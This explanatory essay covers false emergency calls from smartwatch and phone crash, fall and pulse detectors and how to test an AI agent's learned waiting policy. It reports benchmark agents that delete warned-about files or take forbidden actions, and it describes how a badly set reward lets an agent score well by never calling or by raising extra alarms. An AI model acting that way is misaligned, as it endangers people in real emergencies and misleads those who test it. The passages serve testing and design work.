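The usual way of scoring fall detectors misses many of these errors. Researchers cut a short clip around each known fall, cut more clips from periods without a fall, and measure how well the algorithm separates them. A worn detector has to find falls in a continuous signal, and testing on clips can't measure how many false alarms it would give per hour.

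Aderinola and colleagues scored the same trained models by clip and by separate alarm, and in 6 of 20 comparisons the best model depended on the scoring method. One model produced about six false detections for every separate alarm because it kept reacting to the same burst of movement. Scoring by clip counts each detection as an error, but a dispatch centre would receive only one call.

Simulated falls are still common in research. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a recent review, reports accuracies of 95% to 100% for wearable detectors in simulations, mostly with healthy volunteers. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) describes a notable drop in performance when models trained on stored data run on live data.

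None of the field studies above tested an Apple, Google or Samsung watch, so their false alarm rates don't directly apply to those products. Dispatchers have provided some of the best public evidence on commercial devices.

### Roller coasters and ski slopes

Apple launched crash detection in September 2022. Between 18 September and 9 October, iPhones on roller coasters at the Kings Island amusement park made 12 calls to one Ohio dispatch centre (*WCPO*, 2022).

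After the ski season started, the dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated crash calls from the county's four ski areas over one December weekend, and none involved an emergency, The Colorado Sun reported. Pitkin County was getting 15 to 20 such calls a day, Vail about 20, and Grand County 20 to 30. The sheriff in Cook County, Minnesota, which has about 5,200 permanent residents, had counted 155 false calls since 1 December, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

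Skiers could have cancelled these calls during the countdown, which then lasted 20 seconds. Many had their phones deep in a pocket, and helmets and thick clothing made the alert harder to hear or feel. Brett Loeb, who runs Pitkin County's centre, suspected that others felt the vibration but ignored it because they didn't want to answer the phone while skiing. One skier told a dispatcher that his watch had been calling 911 for three days.

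Apple released updates for iPhones in late November and for watches in mid-December without specifying what it had changed, according to MacRumors (2023). Summit County's sheriff said he had seen no drop in calls. In January, Apple sent four people to watch the county's dispatchers at work and promised further changes. None of these reports gives call counts from before and after an update, so the effect of Apple's changes is unclear.

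Apple later lengthened the wait to 40 seconds, which gives skiers more time to notice the alert but can't help much if the phone is under three layers of clothing. Dave Rossi, Summit County's communications director, suggested that the phone should cancel the call if it detects that the user is moving again. The Apple Watch's fall detector already follows a similar rule. Rossi's rule would stop calls from people who had skied on, including those who never noticed the alert, but it could also cancel a call for someone who was badly hurt and trying to crawl.

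### What a silent call takes

The New York Times' *My Watch Thinks I'm Dead* (2023), by Matt Richtel, describes how Summit County handled these calls. The dispatcher sees the caller's location on a map, hears an automated message or silence, and calls back. If nobody answers, a sheriff's sergeant tries calling and texting. If that fails, he asks the ski patrol to look for the person.

By noon on the Sunday of Richtel's visit, crash detection accounted for 11 of the centre's 30 calls. Seven had reached the sergeant, and he had passed four on to the ski patrol.

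Cook County's sheriff estimated that his staff had spent nearly 30 hours on their 155 false calls, or about 12 minutes each. By that estimate, each call took more than 30 times as long as the 20 seconds that Finnish dispatchers needed for most accidental presses of a car's SOS button. A driver who presses the button by mistake can usually say so at once, but when a call is silent, the dispatcher has to find another way to rule out an emergency.

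So a designer can reduce the burden of false calls, even without preventing any, by making it easier for the user to speak to the dispatcher. Many of the skiers didn't know their phones had called anyone. If the phone kept sounding an alarm after the call connected, more of them might notice and explain, although the noise could make it harder for the dispatcher to hear a real victim.

Even at $100 an hour, 12 minutes of dispatchers' time costs only $20. In the earlier calculation, which valued a life at $10 million, a false call had to do about $6,000 of harm to justify waiting 20 seconds instead of 10 on a stopped-pulse alarm, or about $600 if only one alarm in 1,000 was real. The $20 is far below both figures, so the case for a longer wait depends on the harm done by sending crews out needlessly and making other patients wait for them. Neither county published figures on those effects.

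The delay to other callers depends on how many people are on duty. Cook County has one dispatcher at a time, who is also responsible for the inmates in its jail. Pitkin County usually has one or two people taking calls. If its 15 to 20 daily false calls took 12 minutes each, they would use up three to four hours of staff time, most of it during skiing hours. Dispatchers answer calls in the order they arrive, so a false call from a skier's phone can be answered before a call from someone having a heart attack.

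None of these reports identifies a patient who was harmed because of a false call. While Richtel was in the room, a 78-year-old driver with breathing trouble called amid the crash alerts, but the problem Richtel describes was traffic blocking the ambulance. Grand County's sheriff said the automated calls were time-consuming but had not affected dispatch operations. Such harm would be hard to detect, however, because patients who wait an extra two minutes rarely learn why.

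### A million watches

A false call rate that is tiny for one person can add up to a heavy load across a population. The table scales four rates for pulse detectors to a million wearers and assumes 12 minutes of staff time per call. The first three rates come from Google's watch. The fourth is Hup and colleagues' projection for a less selective detector with a 20-second window.

| Rate | Calls a year | Staff hours a year |
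|---|---|---|
| One call, needed or not, per 75 user-years (everyday use) | 13,000 | 2,700 |
| One false call per 21.67 user-years (two studies) | 46,000 | 9,200 |
| One false call per 7.75 user-years (one study) | 129,000 | 26,000 |
| Two false calls per user-year (projection) | 2 million | 400,000 |

According to Gunson and colleagues' figures, the UK has about 7 million emergency ambulance calls a year, which is roughly 100,000 per million people. A million wearers would add almost 50,000 calls a year at the second rate and about 2 million at the fourth, which is 20 times the current number for a population of that size.

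The second rate is based on a single false call, so the true number of false calls could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,000 to 260,000 a year. The everyday figure is probably a better guide, if the people in that group resemble later buyers.

Some of the same million wearers would have real cardiac arrests. *Integrating smartwatch-based out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection into resuscitation systems* gives an incidence of 40 to 100 per 100,000 people a year, which would mean 400 to 1,000 arrests. A detector that caught two-thirds of these would make about 270 to 670 real calls. There would be between 70 and 170 false calls for each real one at 46,000 false calls a year, and between 20 and 50 at the everyday rate.

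There would probably be fewer real calls than this, because people take their watches off to charge them and Google tells people at known high risk of sudden cardiac death not to rely on the feature.

Falls are different because real ones are much more common. Based on figures from Kuczawski and colleagues, about 330,000 of a million people over 65 would fall in a year, and about 67,000 would lie on the floor for more than an hour. A fall detector that made 46,000 false calls a year for this group could still make more useful calls than false ones. A younger group would have far fewer serious falls, and on a ski slope, where falling is part of the sport, nearly all the calls could be false.

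### Is it an acceptable price?

Some dispatchers are willing to take false calls. A supervisor at the dispatch centre in Summit County, Utah, was receiving three to five a day from Apple devices, according to TechSpot's *Apple's crash detection continues to trigger false positives*, but she still asked people to leave crash detection on. "We don't mind taking that call," she said, because her staff wanted to reach anyone who was hurt. In a news report held by the AI Incident Database, a 911 coordinator near Spokane, Washington, who saw a handful of such calls a month, said they were nothing to worry about.

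These centres had far fewer false calls than those in Colorado, which may explain much of the disagreement. Five calls a day are a nuisance, but 20 can take up about half of one person's eight-hour shift. Even in Colorado, some of the calls were for real emergencies. In the same month as the 71 false calls in Summit County, two iPhones called Vail's dispatchers at the same moment, and both owners had been in a car crash. Loeb's staff in Pitkin County had also helped fallen hikers whose watches had called for help.

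The numbers for cardiac arrest can also support this view. If half to three-quarters of the 400 to 1,000 arrests happened with nobody watching, and an automatic call saved one person in 14, as the optimistic Canadian estimate implies, a million watches would save between 14 and 54 lives a year. With 46,000 false calls, there would be about 900 to 3,200 false calls for each life saved, taking up 170 to 650 hours of dispatchers' time, which is far less than health services spend to save a life.

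But this assumes that a dispatcher can clear each false call by phone. Google's watch reports that the wearer has no pulse and isn't responding. If she is asleep with her arm trapped under her, she may not answer the call-back, and the dispatcher has good reason to send the fastest ambulance. Tens of thousands of these trips would cost much more than the phone calls, and some would take an ambulance away from a real cardiac arrest.

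The Björn Steiger Foundation, a German charity that works to improve emergency care, warns that false fall alerts from smartwatches tie up crews whom others may need, according to heise online's *Google Pixel Watch 3 detects cardiac arrest and alerts rescuers*. But the foundation welcomes Google's pulse detector as a first step towards helping people whose hearts stop when they are alone. This is reasonable, because someone who has fallen may be able to call for help, while someone in cardiac arrest can't. But the distinction makes sense only if the pulse detector's false calls stay rare after millions of people have turned it on.

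### When dispatchers stop believing the device

False calls can also hurt other owners of the same device. In late December 2022, Grand County's sheriff decided his dispatchers should ignore automated crash calls from the ski slopes if nobody was on the line. None of those calls had been a real emergency, and he argued that when a skier falls, there is almost always a passer-by who can phone.

That may have been the right choice for a small centre on a busy slope. But a skier knocked unconscious by hitting a tree out of sight of the piste would make the kind of silent call that his staff now ignored. A long run of false calls is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if one call in 200 were real, there would be about a 5% chance of 600 false ones in a row.

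Hampshire's chief constable took a similar position after the fatal crash near Romsey. Each false call makes that position a little more reasonable. Counting only staff time leaves out this harm, which falls on people who did nothing to cause it.

It is less certain whether false alarms discourage users. Ten of Chaudhuri's 18 participants left the trial early, but their rate of false alarms was not clearly higher than that of the people who stayed. Participants also wore the device about as much in the five days after a false alarm as in the five days before. Some liked the researcher's follow-up calls because they showed that somebody was paying attention. However, 18 people are too few to settle the question, and people are more likely to welcome a friendly call from a researcher than a visit from two police officers.

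### Who should pay

The local dispatch centre pays nearly all the cost of a false call from a phone. Apple chooses the thresholds and the countdown and turns crash detection on by default, but doesn't pay for the dispatcher's 12 minutes. Trina Dummer, then the interim head of Summit County's centre, said Apple should set up its own call centre if it wanted the feature.

April Heinze of the National Emergency Number Association put the responsibility on owners instead, saying they should turn the feature off before skiing. This would work for people who remembered, but most of the skiers in Colorado didn't know their phones were calling anyone. Some would also forget to turn it back on for the drive home, when they would be most likely to need it.

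Dummer's proposal would make Apple more like the carmakers whose private service centres screen crash calls before they reach public dispatchers. This might not be expensive. At one false call per 21.67 user-years, 12 minutes per call and $100 an hour, handling the false calls would cost just under a dollar per wearer per year. A real centre would cost more, because it would need night staff and enough spare capacity for busy ski weekends.

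A company that paid for its own false calls would have a reason to prevent them. It might go too far and make its detector miss more emergencies, since the harm from those would still fall on the user. A private operator would also delay help. That may be tolerable on a ski slope, where a patroller is often a few minutes away, but for someone without a pulse, even one minute with an operator would last longer than Google's entire notice window.

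## How to test a timing policy that an agent has learned

A company that wants fewer false calls could train an agent on past alarms to learn how long to wait before calling for help. A learned timing policy is harder to test than a fixed countdown because it may treat every alarm differently, including alarms unlike any in its training. Researchers have so far tested parts of this task, mostly in settings very different from an emergency call.

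### Stepping in at the right moment

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can see danger developing and step in at the right time. Each model read a record of an AI agent at work and decided after each turn whether to stop it. In one case, a tool warns that some files are critical, and the agent later skips the confirmation step and deletes them. The right time to stop the agent begins with the warning and ends just before the deletion.

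The best of the 16 models, GPT-4o, succeeded in 40.74% of the 1,139 cases. It also had to name the exact type of risk to succeed, so this figure understates how often its timing was right. It stopped the agent too early in 31% of cases and too late in under 1%. Sun and colleagues calculated its 68% on-time rate by subtraction, so that rate may include cases where GPT-4o never stepped in. On average, the 16 models stopped the agent too early in 47% of cases.

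Certain words seem to have caused some of the early stops. Replacing words such as "knife", "steam" and "transfer" with neutral ones corrected 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early stops. An emergency assistant with this weakness might react to the word "knife" in a recipe.

PASTABench tests a situation very different from an emergency call. An AI model wrote all the cases. Every case contains a hazard, so stopping is always right in the end, whereas most alarms on a watch are false. GPT-4o made the first set of labels, which may have helped its score, although human checkers agreed with 90% of the final labels. The models tested are much older than the best ones in late 2026.

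The test also counts turns instead of seconds. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) criticises this common practice because language models often fail to track elapsed time. A model that steps in at the right turn may have taken two seconds or forty to reach it.

### Knowing when to hand over a decision

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight models chose between acting and asking a person. The models made predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, and received a hint about how often such predictions are right. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

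The models' actual thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. A threshold above 100% means that the model would usually ask even if the hint put its chance of being right at 100%. GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53% and GPT-5-nano's was 91%, though they belong to the same family. If a company swapped one for the other, an emergency agent could start calling at very different times with no change to its instructions. The company would have to repeat the tests after every change of model.

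Stating the costs and letting the models reason first raised the share of decisions that matched the best policy from 62% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 65% to 87% for GPT-5-mini. Training Qwen on worked cost calculations raised its share to 98–100%, even on a kind of task it had not been trained on.

The trained model did much worse without the hint. It made up a figure for its accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it made the best choice only 48% to 68% of the time. Nobody tells an emergency agent how likely an alarm is to be real, so it has to estimate that chance before its arithmetic can help. The test also doesn't measure time, so asking a person counts the same against the model however long they take to answer.

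A tester can check an agent's estimate and its decision separately. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this for medical advice in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They asked each model how likely a patient was to need emergency care, then asked in a separate query whether to send the patient to hospital. They were re-examining an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of emergencies and needlessly referred about 10% of the other patients.

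GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, was good at ranking patients by risk. It seems to have missed emergencies largely because of an unstated preference for avoiding needless visits. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. The test used written cases, 64 of them emergencies, and none required the model to interpret a patient's silence.

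### Watching a room, a patient and a home

*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents ProAgent, which watches live video and decides up to five times a second whether to step in. On recorded videos, with instructions about what to look for, ProAgent scored 42.43% on F1, which combines the share of its responses that were right with the share of events it caught. The best competing system scored 36.16%.

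ProAgent made 0.04 unmatched responses a minute, far fewer than most of the systems it was compared with, but that would still be about 58 a day if it ran around the clock. When it had only a general role to follow, its F1 fell to 33% and its unmatched responses rose to 0.18 a minute.

ProAgent produced its first words about a second after deciding to respond, while three commercial models took between 14.6 and 19.8 seconds on average. A model that slow could use up an entire 10- to 20-second notice window. In 20 tests where a small robot had to give a warning, ProAgent's timing was off by 1.26 seconds on average. But it spoke or acted directly, with no veto step, and it made no emergency calls. Its developers also caution that a timely response to a recorded video does not establish any physical benefit.

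ICUGuardian is closer in subject because it monitors patients in intensive care. In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replayed the records of 100 past hospital stays to it, one hour at a time. It gave 271 alerts about treatments a patient might soon need, such as a ventilator, and anticipated 48 of the 61 treatments doctors went on to start. That is between five and six alerts for each treatment it anticipated.

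ICUGuardian, which alerts staff to signs that a patient is getting worse, gave 2.6 alerts per detected event when an event was defined by a combination of measurements, and 1.2 when it was defined by a single reading crossing a limit. A simple threshold alarm gave 45.3 alerts per detected event under the combined definition. Alerts per detected event is a useful measure of how much work staff do for each detection, but it leaves out missed events. The simple alarm caught 85% of the events under the combined definition, and ICUGuardian caught 71%.

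On these figures, between 38% and 83% of ICUGuardian's deterioration alerts were real. For a watch, the share can be under 1%. Intensive-care patients are very ill, and the researchers chose stays with many events. ICUGuardian also checks once an hour and alerts staff who are in the building, so its results can't be used to choose between waits of 10 and 20 seconds.

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test to a real emergency call. In its simulated house, an AI model controls a robot and can use the home's cameras and devices. When a smoke alarm or a fall-detecting watch sends an alert, the model has to find out whether the alert is real. Depending on the cause, the task either requires an emergency call or forbids one.

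Six models each tried 20 tasks twice and failed 122 of the 240 runs. They took a forbidden action in 42 of the failed runs and left out a required one in 16. They passed the task with a real fall in 5 of 12 runs and the task with a false fall alert in 9 of 12. GPT-6 Astra passed both of these fall tasks every time. Gemma 4 made only one of the 20 emergency calls that its tasks required.

HomeLoop has no notice window, so it can't test how well a model waits for a veto. Its clock also stops while the model thinks, so it doesn't count thinking time as delay. In the smoke and leak tasks, the typical thinking time before a model stepped in was 5 seconds for Astra, 17 for Gemma and 89 for Qwen3.5-9B.

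### Scoring detection, the wait and the call separately

In a HomeLoop task with three residents, Gemma found the person who had fallen but didn't call anyone. A single pass-or-fail score wouldn't distinguish this from failing to find the person. A test of an emergency agent should therefore give separate scores for detecting the emergency, choosing how long to wait and placing the call.

To score detection, a tester can follow Aderinola and colleagues by running the agent on continuous recordings of people whose data were not used in training. The results should include false alarms per hour and the time from the event to the alarm. Aderinola and colleagues merge alarms less than 60 seconds apart, since a monitoring service would treat them as one event.

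The test recordings need to include plenty of ordinary rest. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a robot that gives an older person 60 seconds to respond before it enters emergency mode. Dozing in a chair or lying on a sofa can start the 60-second wait, but the robot's designers haven't tested how often that would happen in daily life.

To score the wait, the tester takes the alarms as given and compares the agent's choices with a fixed countdown. Changing one detail at a time also helps. For example, the agent should not wait longer when someone is lying still after a hard fall than when the same alarm comes from someone walking about.

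Scoring the call is mostly ordinary software testing. The call should go out once, at the chosen time and with the right location, and a veto should stop it. The tester can repeat this thousands of times on a dummy phone line, including runs with a flat battery, a lost connection or a crashed model.

A timing policy is easier to test if it is a separate program. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small model that decides when a desktop assistant should offer help. It takes 11 milliseconds per decision and picked the right moments better than eight alternatives, some of them large language models. The researchers used it unchanged with 14 different language models. An emergency agent built this way could keep its tested timing policy when its maker replaced the language model. But this model was built for desktop suggestions,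 and a needless suggestion does far less harm than a false emergency call.

### Plotting false calls against delay

A test of a timing policy needs to measure both the share of false alarms that become false calls and the delay in real emergencies. A tester can plot each policy on a graph of these two measures. Fixed countdowns of different lengths form a curve, and a learned policy is worth having only if it beats that curve by making fewer false calls for the same delay.

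Based on Hup and colleagues' figures for vibrating alerts, a fixed 14-second countdown would turn about 1% of false alarms into calls. A learned policy that waits 14 seconds on average in real emergencies should therefore turn clearly fewer than 1% of false alarms into calls. If it doesn't, the fixed countdown is just as good and much easier to test.

An average can hide a few very long waits, so the tester should also report the longest wait and the wait that only one emergency in 20 exceeded. Yamin and colleagues recommend testing a model across a range of stated costs and reporting the whole curve, because a single point may reflect only the model's default preference.

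A tester could also accept a range of good moments instead of one, because nobody can say that a call at 13 seconds is right and one at 14 is wrong. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) does this for an assistant in a group chat, using the earliest and latest moments that people found acceptable.

### People whom the average hides

Suppose an agent gives 1,000 false alarms, 900 to people who are awake and 100 to people who are asleep. If 0.5% of the first group and 40% of the second fail to cancel, the agent makes about 45 false calls, an overall rate of about 4.5% that is far from the rate in either group.

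A learned policy can also give disabled users too little time to respond. Someone with a tremor may need 25 seconds to hit a small button. If only 2% of users have a tremor, a policy that learns from everyone's alarms will mostly suit the other 98%. The tester should report false calls and delays separately by age, disability, type of alarm and whether the user was asleep.

Dividing the alarms into small groups soon leaves too little data in each. Four age bands, three types of alarm, and two states (asleep or awake) make 24 combinations, so 1,000 alarms would average about 40 per combination. The tester has to decide beforehand which groups matter most and recruit more people from them.

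Results also vary between homes. Gemma took no forbidden actions in HomeLoop's main house but took some in 15 of 174 runs in ten other homes. It passed 42% of the 174 runs, compared with the 60% expected from its results in the main house.

### Vetoes that train the agent badly

A veto doesn't prove that an alarm was false. *Personalized Fall Detection by Balancing Data with Selective Feedback Using Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes a watch that asks the wearer to confirm each fall. It records "no" as a false alarm and later uses the answers to retrain the detector for that wearer. If a confused person taps "no" after a real fall, the detector is trained to treat similar falls as false alarms, and the watch may not ask about the next one.

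An agent that learns to treat every veto as a false alarm could often be wrong. Swiss patients wearing a defibrillator vest held off the shock in 89 of 111 episodes of dangerous heart rhythm, so such an agent would have mislabelled 80% of them.

The maker therefore needs another way to find out what happened. It could phone a sample of users the next day, or ask permission to check their medical records. A random sample would find few mistakes. If 10 of 10,000 vetoes were mistaken, a sample of 500 would more likely than not miss them all. The maker should sample more heavily from vetoes where the sensors still showed signs of danger, and correct for this when it calculates the overall rate of mistakes.

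Unanswered notices need follow-up too, because the maker can't tell whether a person was unconscious or in the shower unless someone reports what the ambulance crew found.

### What a call hides

If an agent calls for help at 20 seconds, testers can't know whether the user would have cancelled at 25. Statisticians call such data censored. Assuming these users would never have answered makes a longer window look less useful than it is, while leaving them out makes users look quicker to respond than they are.

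Suppose an agent raises 200 false alarms and randomly assigns 100 of them a 10-second window and the other 100 a 20-second window. In each group, users cancel 90 alarms in the first 10 seconds. The remaining 10 in the 10-second group become calls. In the 20-second group, users cancel 6 of the remaining 10 before the window ends, and the other 4 become calls.

Users cancelled 186 of the 200 alarms, or 93%, but only half of the alarms ran long enough to show what users do after 10 seconds. At 10 seconds, 10% of the alarms were still uncancelled, and 40% of those that kept running stayed uncancelled until 20 seconds. Multiplying these percentages gives a better estimate for the 20-second window, with 4% of alarms uncancelled and 96% cancelled. This is the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study before it ends.

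The method works here because the longer window was assigned at random. If the agent had given it mainly to sleepers, the data for the later seconds would mostly describe sleepers.

The device could also keep its cancel button on the screen after the call starts and record late presses. But a dispatcher's voice may wake people who would have slept through a longer countdown, so late presses are an imperfect guide to whether more time would have prevented the call.

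### Testing a new policy on old alarms

A maker with data from a 20-second countdown can estimate roughly how a 10-second window would work by counting how many users cancelled within 10 seconds. The estimate is rough because people may respond more slowly when the screen shows 20 seconds. The data don't show how many more users would cancel if they had 30 seconds.

The maker can fill this gap by varying the window at random within limits it already considers safe, such as 10 to 20 seconds for a stopped pulse. The risk is small, since by the earlier figures, even waiting 20 seconds every time instead of 10 would lead to one extra death in about 1,300 cardiac arrests. The agent has to record the probability of each choice and the information it had at the time.

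The maker can then estimate how a new policy would have performed by giving more weight to alarms where the old policy happened to do what the new one would do. The estimate is

V = (1/n) · Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · yᵢ

Here n is the number of alarms. For alarm i, xᵢ is what the agent knew, aᵢ is the window it used, and yᵢ is the result, such as 1 for a false call and 0 otherwise. The old policy chose that window with probability b, and the new policy would choose it with probability π.

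In the next invented example, an agent gives 200 false alarms and picks a window of 10 or 20 seconds with equal probability.

| | 10-second window | 20-second window |
|---|---|---|
| User awake | 2 false calls from 50 alarms | 1 false call from 50 alarms |
| User asleep | 30 false calls from 50 alarms | 20 false calls from 50 alarms |

The new policy would always wait 10 seconds for people who are awake and 20 for people who are asleep. Alarms that match it get a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the rest get zero. The matching alarms led to 22 false calls, so the estimated false-call rate is 2 × 22 / 200 = 22%. The same method gives 21% for a fixed 20-second window and 32% for a fixed 10-second one. The new policy would make almost as few false calls as the fixed 20-second window, while calling 10 seconds sooner for anyone it judged to be awake.

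The estimate becomes unreliable if the old policy rarely did what the new one would do. If the old policy had used the longer window for only 2 of the 100 sleepers, each of those alarms would have a weight of 50, and a single false call would add 25 percentage points to the result. If it had never used the longer window for sleepers, there would be no such alarms to reweight.

The problem is worse for an agent that makes a new random choice every second, because the weights multiply. A ratio of 1.1 each second becomes a weight of 6.7 after 20 seconds. Choosing the whole window at random once, when the alarm starts, avoids this. The general problem is called off-policy evaluation, and *Learning When-to-Treat Policies* (2019) addresses it for the timing of medical treatment.

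Reweighting can't correct wrong labels, and it is reliable only if people respond to the new policy as they did to the old one. Users who get used to a shorter countdown may learn to react faster, or they may stop wearing the watch.

### Three hundred emergencies without a miss

Suppose an agent handles 300 real emergencies and misses none. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of missing none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the miss rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out 0.5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the miss rate after a clean record is 3 divided by the number of emergencies, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 emergencies with no misses.

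Collecting 300 cardiac arrests would take at least 300,000 years of wear. If 30 of them happened during sleep and the agent missed none, the upper limit on its miss rate for sleepers would still be about 10%. Even a perfect score on ProAgent's 20 warning tests would have left a 14% miss rate plausible. Repeated emergencies in the same people provide less evidence than the same number in different people.

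Tools such as Google's inflatable cuff can simulate hundreds of emergencies for testing a detector. They are much less useful for testing the wait before a call, because a volunteer wearing the cuff is awake and knows what is going on.

A maker will collect plenty of evidence about false calls before it has much about missed cardiac arrests. If 10,000 people wore Google's watch for a year, the watches would place about 133 calls at their everyday rate, but only 5 to 10 of the wearers would have a cardiac arrest. A maker that adjusts its agent after each year's results may therefore keep reducing false calls without noticing that the agent has started to miss emergencies.

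### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

An agent in training adjusts its behaviour to raise a score, called the reward. If the reward leaves something out, the agent can score well while doing its job badly. The table compares three simple policies on 10,000 alarms, of which 100 are real. It is based on the response figures from Hup and colleagues and on the assumption that nobody in a real emergency cancels.

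| Policy | False calls | Needed calls made | Right about whether to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Call at once | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| Wait 20 seconds, then call | About 40 | 100 | 99.6% |

An agent that never calls gets a perfect score if the reward counts only false calls, and scores almost as well as the 20-second countdown if the reward counts right decisions. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) gives a real example from a test of predicting when people step in to correct a web-browsing agent. A policy that predicted no intervention at every step was right 85.3% of the time but scored zero on timing.

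If a test counts each cancelled alarm as a success, on the assumption that the window prevented a false call, an agent could raise its score by giving more false alarms for people to cancel or by waiting longer. Its score would also rise when someone cancelled by mistake in a real emergency.

A better reward penalizes both harm from delay and false calls, as in the formula for the best wait, and adds a small penalty for each notice. It has to count a missed emergency as missed even if the user pressed Cancel, which is why the follow-up calls matter.

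The size of each penalty matters too. HomeLoop counts a needless action and a missed emergency as equal failures, though ElMallah and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences differ. Equal penalties are tolerable for comparing models, but an agent trained on that score would learn that a false call is as bad as leaving an injured person on the floor.

### Simulations, silent trials and staged release

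Simulation is the safest place to begin, because a tester can stage thousands of falls and fires without hurting anyone. The simulated clock should keep running while the model computes its response. ElMallah and colleagues cite a simulated disaster in which GPT-4 was the strongest agent when the simulator paused for it, but did worse on average than a simple set of rules when the hazards kept spreading as it computed. The main weakness of simulation is that simulated residents cancel as quickly as the programmer decides, so they can't show how real ones respond.

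In a silent trial, the new agent runs on real devices and records what it would have done, while the existing rule still controls emergency calls. This measures false alarms in daily life at no added risk to the user. But users never see the new agent's notices, so the trial can't show whether they would have cancelled the call.

Replaying old records has a similar limit. ICUGuardian gave 128 alerts about treatments that doctors never started during the patient's stay. In 83 of these cases, the patient had a relevant abnormal reading at the time, so some of the alerts might have been useful. A replay can't show whether they were, because nobody acted on them.

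Only a release to real users shows how people respond to the agent's timing. The maker could start with a few thousand volunteers and randomly assign each to the learned policy or a fixed countdown. At first, the calls could go to a private operator who checks them before contacting the dispatch centre, although that adds delay and may be unsafe for alarms about a stopped pulse. The maker should decide in advance what would end the trial, such as one missed call after a correct detection, or twice as many false calls as with the countdown.

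A trial of this size would measure false calls well, but it would include too few emergencies to rule out rare misses.

### Limits that the model can't change

Testing can't rule out rare misses, so there is a strong case for enforcing limits outside the learned model on how long the agent waits, such as the 10 to 40 seconds suggested earlier. A timer starts when the alarm does. If 40 seconds pass without a veto, the timer places the call, even if the model is still computing or has crashed.

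Language models often misjudge time, which is another reason to use a separate timer. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked AI agents to work on tasks for set periods, from about a minute to several days. GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2, and Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. On the shortest request for each task, Fable typically took 1.8 times as long as requested. An error of that size would turn a 40-second wait into 72 seconds. The agents made these errors even though they could check a clock while they worked.

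The 40-second limit also changes what a tester has to prove. Without it, a learned policy might never call, and even 300 emergencies without a missed call would leave a miss rate of nearly 1% possible. The limit ensures that the agent calls within 40 seconds of a correct detection unless someone cancels. Based on Hup and colleagues' survival figures, waiting 40 seconds every time instead of 10 would cause about one extra death in 440 cardiac arrests. A regulator can decide whether that is acceptable before the agent handles any real emergencies.

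With limits on the wait, a sleeper who needs a minute to wake up will set off a false call, and a person whose emergency is almost certain still has to wait 10 seconds. The maker can reduce these problems by setting different limits for each type of alarm. Limits don't help someone whose emergency the detector missed or who cancelled by mistake.

Fixed rules can also fail. ICUGuardian uses a fixed rule to block repeated alerts about the same problem, and its scores dropped substantially when the researchers removed this part. But the rule also blocked an alert for one of the 13 treatments that ICUGuardian failed to anticipate. Similarly, a rule that stops a watch from calling twice about the same fall could block the call for a second, worse fall a few minutes later. The maker therefore has to test the fixed rules as carefully as the learned policy.
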